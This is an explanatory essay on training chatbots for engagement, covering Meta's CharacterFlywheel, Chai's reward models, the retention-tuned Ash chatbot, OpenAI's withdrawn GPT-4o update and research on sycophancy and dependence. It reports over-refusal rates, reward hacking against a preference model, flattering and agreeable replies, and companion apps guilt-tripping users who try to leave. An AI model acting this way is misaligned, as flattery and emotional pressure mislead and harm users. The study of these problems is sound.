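Developers of an AI character have no task to check, so they need some other sign that a reply was good. The easiest one to collect is what the user did next. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, was already using such signs in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) automatically labelled replies from the app's logs. One rule labelled a reply good if the user kept talking after it, and another did so if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. They trained a small reward model to predict the label. The app then drafted four replies to each message and sent the one the model scored highest.

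Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users and followed them for thirty days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that most lengthened conversations improved retention the least. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is fairly clear, but the difference between the last two could be noise. The result supports the idea that returning to an app is a more deliberate choice than sending one more message. It also suggests that a user who rejects a reply gives better information than one who continues the conversation.

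Irvine and colleagues assumed that a chatbot made for chitchat should be as engaging as possible. They collected star ratings of single replies but did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent more time on the app.

### One round of Meta's process

Meta has since published a much fuller account of the same kind of work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters. People use AI Studio to create and share these characters, and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The paper does not cover Meta AI, the general assistant in the same apps. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and March 2025.

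Meta's stated goal is to raise engagement, but it can't train on engagement directly. Nobody can calculate how a small change to one of the model's 70 billion parameters would affect how often people open a chat. An A/B test can measure the effect of a finished model, but it takes a week. So Meta trains reward models that score a reply immediately, uses them to improve the chatbot a little, releases the result and watches how people use it. It then collects new conversations and starts again.

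Each round begins with a sample of users' conversations. Meta filters out material that fails privacy or safety checks, removes near-duplicate messages, and balances what is left. At least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no character can supply more than 3%. Without that limit, the model might mostly learn to play a few popular characters.

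Annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. In a second version, they chat with the character themselves and choose a reply at every turn. They also flag stock phrases and false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), and they rewrite poor replies. Meta drops pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model might otherwise learn only to favor replies that are longer or have more emojis.

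These choices train the preference model, which is the main reward model. Training adjusts its scores, r, to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ]

The expression in square brackets is the usual reward-model probability of the choice the annotator made. If the model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen reply is two points below, it is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, and training corrects them most strongly.

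Meta also trained user-signal models on what people did in the apps. These models predict whether a user will write again within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or send written feedback. Meta found only the predictions of another message and of a thumbs-up reliable enough to use, and it uses them only in the next step, rejection sampling.

In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to each sampled conversation. The reward models rank them, and the best one goes into the training data if its score is high enough. Some candidates come from a much larger model that would be too expensive to run in the apps. Fine-tuning on the selected replies teaches the chatbot to write the sort of reply on its first attempt that used to be the best of several. A short extra round of training on preference pairs then fixes urgent problems with safety and style.

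The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the preference model scores the replies. Training holds the earlier conversation fixed and considers only the next reply, so the character isn't rewarded for where that reply leads ten messages later. This limits how well it can learn to steer someone over time, although a system with a longer planning horizon would not have the same limit.

Meta then compares the candidate with the current model in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

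### Breadth and depth

Meta reports two results from each test. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the amount of activity per person, averaged only over people who were active at all:

breadth = average over all users of (active days ÷ days in the test)

depth = total activity ÷ number of users with any activity

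The main text does not define activity, but the appendix gives "total sends" as an example, so it is presumably the number of messages. Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage difference between the two groups. If the average user is active on 2.00 days a week with the old model and 2.176 with the new one, the lift in breadth is 100 × (2.176 ÷ 2.00 − 1), or 8.8%.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive people. Suppose 50 active users send 1,000 messages in a week, an average of 20 each. A new version then causes ten light users, who had been sending five messages each, to stop using the chatbot. The other 40 still send 950, an average of 23.75. Depth has risen by 19%, although fewer people sent fewer messages in total. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

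The table gives the results for the eight versions that followed the launch. The last two columns show win rates, which measure how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same message.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
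| 9 (Sep 2024) | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep 2024) | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct 2024) | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov 2024) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (Feb 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (Mar 2025) | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight models had positive lift. That count applies to breadth and depth separately. Version 8 did not improve one and version 12 did not improve the other, so six models improved both. Five of the gains in breadth and five of the gains in depth were statistically significant.

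These effects are very large compared with those of changes to a feed. Meta's record Reels improvement raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. The measures differ, and a new product is easier to improve than one that engineers have been tuning for a decade. Still, a single update to a character model can change people's behaviour as much as dozens of feed releases might.

If each test used the previous version as its baseline, the eight lifts compound to about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth. Some of this gain came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10 the characters began to send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main source of that version's gain.

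Fresh data also helped. Meta trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### When the reward model stops working

Version 12 looked like the best model yet on users' conversations. The preference model scored its replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, however, the win rate was only 43.7%. When real people used it, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

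Nie and colleagues diagnose reward-model overfitting. The preference model learned from a limited number of comparisons, and its scores are most reliable for replies like the ones annotators saw. A little training against those scores tends to produce better replies. With more training, the chatbot starts to produce replies that score well only because of errors in the preference model. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

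The preference model is inaccurate enough to allow such mistakes. The December 2024 version agreed with annotators on 74.6% of comparisons in prepared conversations and 65.0% in conversations that annotators held themselves. On data collected after their training, earlier versions agreed with annotators only about 55–60% of the time on prepared conversations and 50–55% on live ones, while guessing would score 50%. A preference model goes out of date within months, so Meta has to keep retraining it.

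Annotators also disagree about what is engaging. When Meta tested preference models against the opinion of one randomly chosen annotator, training seemed to make almost no difference. The improvement appeared only on pairs where three annotators all agreed. On those pairs, training raised the accuracy of the main type of model from about 67% to 71%.

After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits and that engagement recovered. But their appendix lists a 68.1% win rate on user traffic for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, with excellent results.

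The ceiling is therefore based on a single failure and has two counterexamples. The gap between the win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But with only one bad release, this could also be a coincidence.

Either alarm protects Meta if the reward model stops predicting engagement, but not if engagement stops reflecting what is good for users. In the second case, the win rates could look normal and the A/B test would show a success.

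### Thumbs, hearts and goodbyes

Nie and colleagues concluded that users' own reactions were unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning, though training on them might seem simpler than using annotators. They found that predictions of whether a user would send another message or give a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, but gave four reasons not to train on these signals directly.

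Feedback often comes late. When a chatbot asks a sensible question before answering, users tend to leave the question unrated and give the answer a thumbs-up. A model trained on these ratings therefore learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer good.

People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The user-signal model therefore learns to associate a thumbs-up with flattery as well as with farewells. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had made the assistant flatter and agree with people instead of giving them good advice.

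The balance of positive and negative reactions varies a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, without measuring the quality of a reply. A chatbot trained on that model's scores might then steer every conversation toward the kind that gets the most positive reactions.

The last problem is context. Someone who has enjoyed a chat for ten minutes is likely to react well to almost any reply, so the models gave too much weight to the user's earlier mood and too little to the reply they were supposed to score.

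Meta therefore uses these signals only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling. A bad score there can at worst lead to the wrong choice from a handful of replies that a model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning could keep pushing the chatbot toward stranger replies. The restriction reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the chance that a user will write again still helps decide which replies the next version is trained to imitate.

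Another Meta team had already tried direct training on Meta AI, the general assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. They used the prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, with at least a million messages for each.

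| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the assistant started saying goodbye. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone was noticeably bubblier.

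Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the most aggressive version's 28% rise amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. Its answers were also slightly worse in general. The 16% drop in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report is hard to interpret because helpfulness scores have no natural zero, but under the usual formula for such scores, a difference of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the more helpful answer about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues favoured the middle version.

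Training on hearts made the assistant end conversations too soon, while training on the chance of another message should make it drag them out. Both signals count as engagement, and each is associated with higher retention in at least one experiment or survey of users' behaviour, so it is hard to predict how an assistant "optimised for engagement" will behave unless the company names the signal.

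### How the characters changed

Over the 15 versions, Meta's characters became more cheerful and more willing to go along with what users asked. An AI judge rated 47.3% of replies as positive in tone in the first version and 63.0% in the eighth, the last for which there is a figure. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76.3% in version 4 to 94.9% in version 11. The characters also got much better at staying in character, as the share of replies that broke the instructions in the character's description fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

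The false refusal rate fell less steadily. On internal test conversations, it rose from 19.6% in the first version to 29.0% in the fifth, then fell to 14.6% by the last. On users' conversations, version 9 wrongly refused in 48.8% of cases. The rate fell to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15.

Most users presumably welcomed these changes. A character that refuses nearly half of the harmless requests it gets, or lectures people who came for a story, is a bad product, and fixing it should raise engagement because it serves users better. This resembles the early part of the curve in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where engagement and welfare rise together. One could not tell from Meta's results where the two stop rising together.

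The refusal figures also cover only one kind of mistake. They show that the characters refused less often, but not whether they also started to accept more requests they should have refused. Nie and colleagues describe safety classifiers, human review and adversarial testing before each release, but publish no rate of harmful replies.

Some habits spread even when the reward model cannot reward them. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. Each version trains on conversations with recent versions, so a habit can grow from one round to the next unless someone cleans the data, as Meta now does.

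The focus on social chat weakened other skills. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Nie and colleagues use as their baseline. On one programming test it scored 66.6%, against 86.0% for the baseline. These losses matter little when the chatbot is playing a character, and somewhat more if users also ask it for help with homework.

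The appendix reports 34 measures across the versions. None of them covers users' wellbeing, such as loneliness, sleep, regret or time with friends, although Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being". The closest is positive sentiment, which measures the character's mood, not the user's. The paper also includes no user survey and no separate results for the heaviest users.

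Meta may well have such data and have left it out. But the published process for choosing a model does not include wellbeing, so Meta could release a version that passed the safety checks and raised engagement even if it left people worse off. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people are growing dependent on a character or enjoying a novelty. Facebook at least surveyed users repeatedly after its 2018 feed change.

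### A therapy-style chatbot tuned on retention

Ash is a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. It is not part of a social platform, but its developers optimise next-day retention, a familiar platform metric, and, unusually, defend that choice in print. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe eight rounds of changes aimed at retention.

Slingshot rewrites the model's system prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. In each round, AI agents analyse recent conversations, identify what seems to be going wrong and draft new prompts. Clinical experts review the drafts, and one to three drafts are then A/B tested against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The draft with the biggest gain in retention becomes the new prompt, unless automated checks show that it increases safety violations or sycophancy. If no draft beats the current prompt, Slingshot keeps the current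 one. The agents' work costs about $66 a round and takes roughly an hour, so a small company can optimise for engagement almost as fast as it can run the tests.

Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner. Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives a total increase in retention of 29.4%, but Zhu and colleagues explain that this is too high because of what statisticians call the winner's curse. If three drafts are equally good and the test is noisy, one will come out ahead by luck, and the company will pick it and record its lucky score as the size of the improvement.

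To correct for it, Zhu and colleagues pull each measured gain toward 1.02%, the estimated average effect of all 19 drafts they tested:

adjusted gain = 1.02 + b × (measured gain − 1.02)

The factor b lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for noisier tests. The first round had a measured gain of 5.91%, but its test was so noisy that b was only 0.12, which reduces the gain to about 1.6%. After this correction, the seven gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the winners clearly beat the prompt they replaced in their own tests, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from combining the rounds. Meta's lifts may also be somewhat inflated, since Nie and colleagues make no such correction.

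The winning prompts tell Ash to let the user decide how personal a conversation gets and to give practical advice to people who ask for it. If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that the real problem is a loss of control. If someone wants to drop a subject, Ash should drop it. A change labelled "Honest over agreeable" raised measured retention by 5.12% and was one of the two clear winners. At least for this product, some of the behaviour that brings people back the next day is also what a good counsellor might do.

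An acceptable retention result did not rule out other problems, however. In the fourth round, a draft prompt meant to make Ash briefer had acceptable retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. The separate check for sycophancy kept the draft from being adopted. Sycophancy is not among the 34 measures in Meta's appendix.

### Is retention a fair stand-in for getting better?

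Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for choosing retention over clinical measures. First, software records retention automatically, whereas questionnaires are a burden and the people who keep answering them are not typical. Second, Ash users who engage more also improve more in depression. Third, researchers can measure a long-term benefit only if enough people come back. They concede that retention is a convenient proxy and that the outcomes they ultimately care about are too slow and costly to optimise directly.

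The first reason is sound, and it also led feeds to use clicks. The third justifies trying to keep people long enough to help them, but it doesn't settle when to stop. Retention figures don't distinguish a person who recovers and no longer needs Ash from one who gave up on it.

To support the second reason, Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on another study of Ash. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) sorted users by how they used the app. Only 298 of them filled in a depression questionnaire both at the start and three weeks later, so the study used a model to estimate depression scores for 23,813 users. By these estimates, depression fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users and by 0.13 among those who dropped out early.

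Nobody assigned these people to use Ash more or less. Those who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep using it, and those who felt no benefit may have left. People also tend to look for help when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved somewhat anyway. Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different kinds of use were associated with different outcomes.

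A later study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker link. It followed 1,284 new users of the chatbot Ash for four weeks. On average, their sleep, relationships and life satisfaction improved a little. But the number of days they used Ash accounted for only about 1% of the differences in later life satisfaction, after adjusting for each person's starting level. Ten extra days of use went with an increase of about 0.27 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

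People who sent more messages felt more strongly that they and Ash were working toward shared goals, but the number of messages did not predict any of the measures of daily functioning. If Meta's engagement depth counts messages, this is a reason to doubt that a rise of 19.4% did users much good, though Ash and Meta's characters serve different purposes.

The study had no control group and included only people who were still answering questions after four weeks. They were also heavy users, with a median of 39 hours on the app in 28 days, although this may include time when the app was open but idle. Three of the four researchers list Slingshot as an affiliation. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) reports that active users of Ash had better health and work outcomes than people who signed up but did not become active. It also states that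 the comparison can't establish cause, because the two groups were self-selected.

These studies make it plausible that people who benefit from Ash tend to return to it. A company that optimises retention needs a stronger claim, that changing the chatbot to make more people return will also help more of them get better. Slingshot could test this by keeping a random group of users on the original prompt for several months and comparing their symptoms with everyone else's. It has no such group because its policy is not to leave users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. Much of its evidence that a prompt is worse comes from the retention figures.

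## Flattery and dependence when approval is rewarded

People enjoy hearing that they are right, and an assistant can write that approval for one person, about whatever is on that person's mind. A feed ranker can do little with this preference because it only chooses among existing posts. It can find posts by people who share a user's politics, but not one saying she was right to leave her sister off the guest list.

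The approval also has to feel as if it comes from someone. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) draw on older research to argue that people respond socially to a technology when it both gives social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and seems like the source of a message rather than a channel for other people's messages. A chatbot meets both conditions, whereas most people feel no relationship with a recommender, even though it holds a great deal of data about them.

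### How approval earns a reward

Ratings reward agreement most directly. Someone who asks for code will probably give a thumbs-down if it doesn't run, even if the answer flatters them. But someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly can't test the answer. They have to judge it by how it sounds, and can easily mistake a welcome answer for a good one.

Even a slight preference for agreement can turn into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over a frank one 55% of the time. In the standard reward model, the agreeable reply then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If reinforcement learning runs to its optimum, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds of an agreeable reply become

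new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out writing both kinds of reply equally often and β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1. The model now agrees 88% of the time, although users preferred agreement only 55% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it pushes in this direction.

Rewarding an assistant for the number of further messages users send encourages agreement less consistently than rewarding approval does. People also write back to argue, and someone who has just been told they were right may see no reason to continue.

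Return visits depend on how people remember the conversation, and an assistant's approval should make that memory pleasant. People may take much longer to find out whether the advice was good, since a bad decision to leave a job or stop speaking to a brother can look fine for months. A retention test that lasts a day or a week will end too early to detect such mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial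 on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The weights work much as they do in a feed's value model. Suppose the main reward favours a frank answer by 0.4 and the ratings favour a flattering one by 0.6. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

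OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

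The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

The small group of users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was partly using ratings to check a model it had trained on ratings. A model that had become too agreeable should do well on such a test.

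Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good metrics over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

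OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it is an early assessment by the company responsible. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven. Meta's experiment with hearts isolates its cause better, but the assistant mainly learned to say goodbye. Other researchers at Meta did link thumbs-up data with flattery.

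OpenAI caught the problem within three days, whereas Facebook kept its 2018 formula for years. But the flattery in this case was obvious. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that users found the model almost impossible to disagree with, and that there was a backlash. An update that made ChatGPT only slightly more flattering might have passed the same tests and stayed in place.

### How often models take the user's side

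Sycophancy did not end with the rollback. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Excluding replies that took no clear position, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average.

The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, because the article presents the models' results as differences from the human rate. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, so a 48-point gap would mean the models affirmed it about 87% of the time.

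Advice questions often have no right answer, so Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, but the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time. In a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed 47%.

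Reddit's verdict is a harsh standard. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed people a sample of posts like these, and participants thought the writer was in the wrong only 62% of the time, so some of the models' disagreement with Reddit may be reasonable. Cheng and colleagues report that their result holds when they use the judgments of paid online workers instead.

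Isley and colleagues also object more broadly that many tests of sycophancy look for signs such as validation, indirect language or a positive tone, which people who are good at disagreeing also use. Psychologists call this receptiveness, which means showing that you have thought about the other person's view while remaining free to reject it. Among human and AI replies that told the writer they were in the wrong, the more receptive ones also got higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.64.

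To test whether manner alone was responsible, the researchers had a language model rewrite human replies more receptively without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same 98% of the time, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the writer was in the wrong liked them at least as much. A company that trained its assistant to do well on such sycophancy tests could make it needlessly harsh.

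The objection is weaker against Cheng and colleagues, because they measure whether a reply affirms the action, not whether it is polite. A reply such as "I can see why you were angry, but you should apologise" should not count as affirmation.

Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once in a neutral third-person version, to separate the substance of their answers from the manner. A score of 0.5 means the verdict does not favour the user, and a higher score means it does. The leading 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favour the user on this test. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

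*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for seven mostly older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first asked each model to comment on the narrator of a Reddit post, then sent it the same post as a message from a user, with no question attached. Between 28% and 46% of the critical judgments disappeared. The reverse was rare. Llama, for example, dropped 46% of its criticisms but turned only 4% of its favourable judgments into critical ones.

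Part of this gap may come from the missing question, since a person who tells a story isn't necessarily asking for a verdict. But people often bring problems to chatbots without asking a question. When Li and colleagues added information about the user's mood, most models withheld more criticism. The effect was largest for loneliness and distress, and the models often avoided giving an opinion instead of openly agreeing. An assistant with memory could record that someone has been lonely and soften its advice in later conversations.

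Tact and deference are different, but they are hard to separate in training. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it had begun to side with the user. When it first settled on a judgment and then rephrased its reply, the score barely changed. Users may give a thumbs-up because they appreciated the tact or because they liked being told they were right, so a model trained on that feedback will learn both tact and deference.

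### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how sycophantic replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on seven-point scales after agreement than after disagreement.

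| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, the live chat raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10%. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgments.

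The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. A chatbot that talked people into apologies they did not owe would have scored well on willingness to repair. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered participants toward ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distress. People may also be easiest to sway in such conflicts.

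*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The first found that people seek emotional support and recognition from friends and family much more than from AI. In the second, a sycophantic chatbot provided more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more recognition (by 0.73) than a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Participants did not find the sycophantic chatbot significantly more informative.

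In the third study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots and then imagined taking it to someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected that being understood would take more effort (by 0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). These effects may be bad for their friendships, but they suggest that agreement could shorten a conversation, which a company that measured success by message counts would not want.

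In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with their social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. With a difference of this size (0.20 SD), a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

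People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that human company seemed worse by comparison with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not vary the gap, so it can't prove that the gap caused the dissatisfaction. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The researchers found no difference in emotional well-being between the groups, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade after three weeks.

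### Intending to return, and returning

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated chatbot replies that agreed with them 9–15% higher in quality and generally trusted the chatbot more. They also said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same agreeableness that causes the harm also drives engagement.

Their evidence supports this conclusion for ratings. For return visits, the only evidence is a questionnaire answer that paid participants gave after one reply or one conversation. Nobody recorded whether they came back. In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three chatbots and said which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to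 talk to, and they chose it for useful advice no more often than the others. They were comparing real conversations, but they were still only stating a preference.

There is little measured evidence on whether flattery brings people back, and what exists somewhat contradicts the idea. Retention on Ash, the mental-health chatbot, rose with the prompt that put honesty before agreement. People who use such an app may want honesty more than most, and the prompt may have changed other things too. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that flattery increases retention.

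Research on companion apps shows that people's behaviour can also contradict their stated intentions. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chat logs, people said goodbye in 11–23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest conversations. Heavy users therefore give an app the most opportunities to talk them out of leaving.

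The researchers tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. The companion answered 37% of the goodbyes with emotional pressure. Some replies guilt-tripped the user for leaving so early, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back.

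In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People who have just said goodbye normally do very little, so even a large multiple may mean only a few more messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity, or because they were angry and wanted to object, rather than for enjoyment. In the final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

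In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, almost all the time a user spends chatting after saying goodbye is more than they wanted to spend, because they had already decided to leave. Replies that prolong the chat at that point could therefore pass a test that counts messages, but might fail one that measures retention over several months.

The audit can't establish why the companions behave this way. A company may have written the behaviour into a prompt, or a model may have learned it from fiction and role-play. Training with a reward model like Chai's could also have taught it, since a guilt-inducing farewell is one way to score well, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

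### Heavy use and loneliness

The most detailed evidence on dependence comes from two linked 2025 studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

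Even among these heavy users, most rarely or never showed a given emotional sign, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people's behaviour changed little during the study, but one small group became more emotional and another became less so. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the changes.

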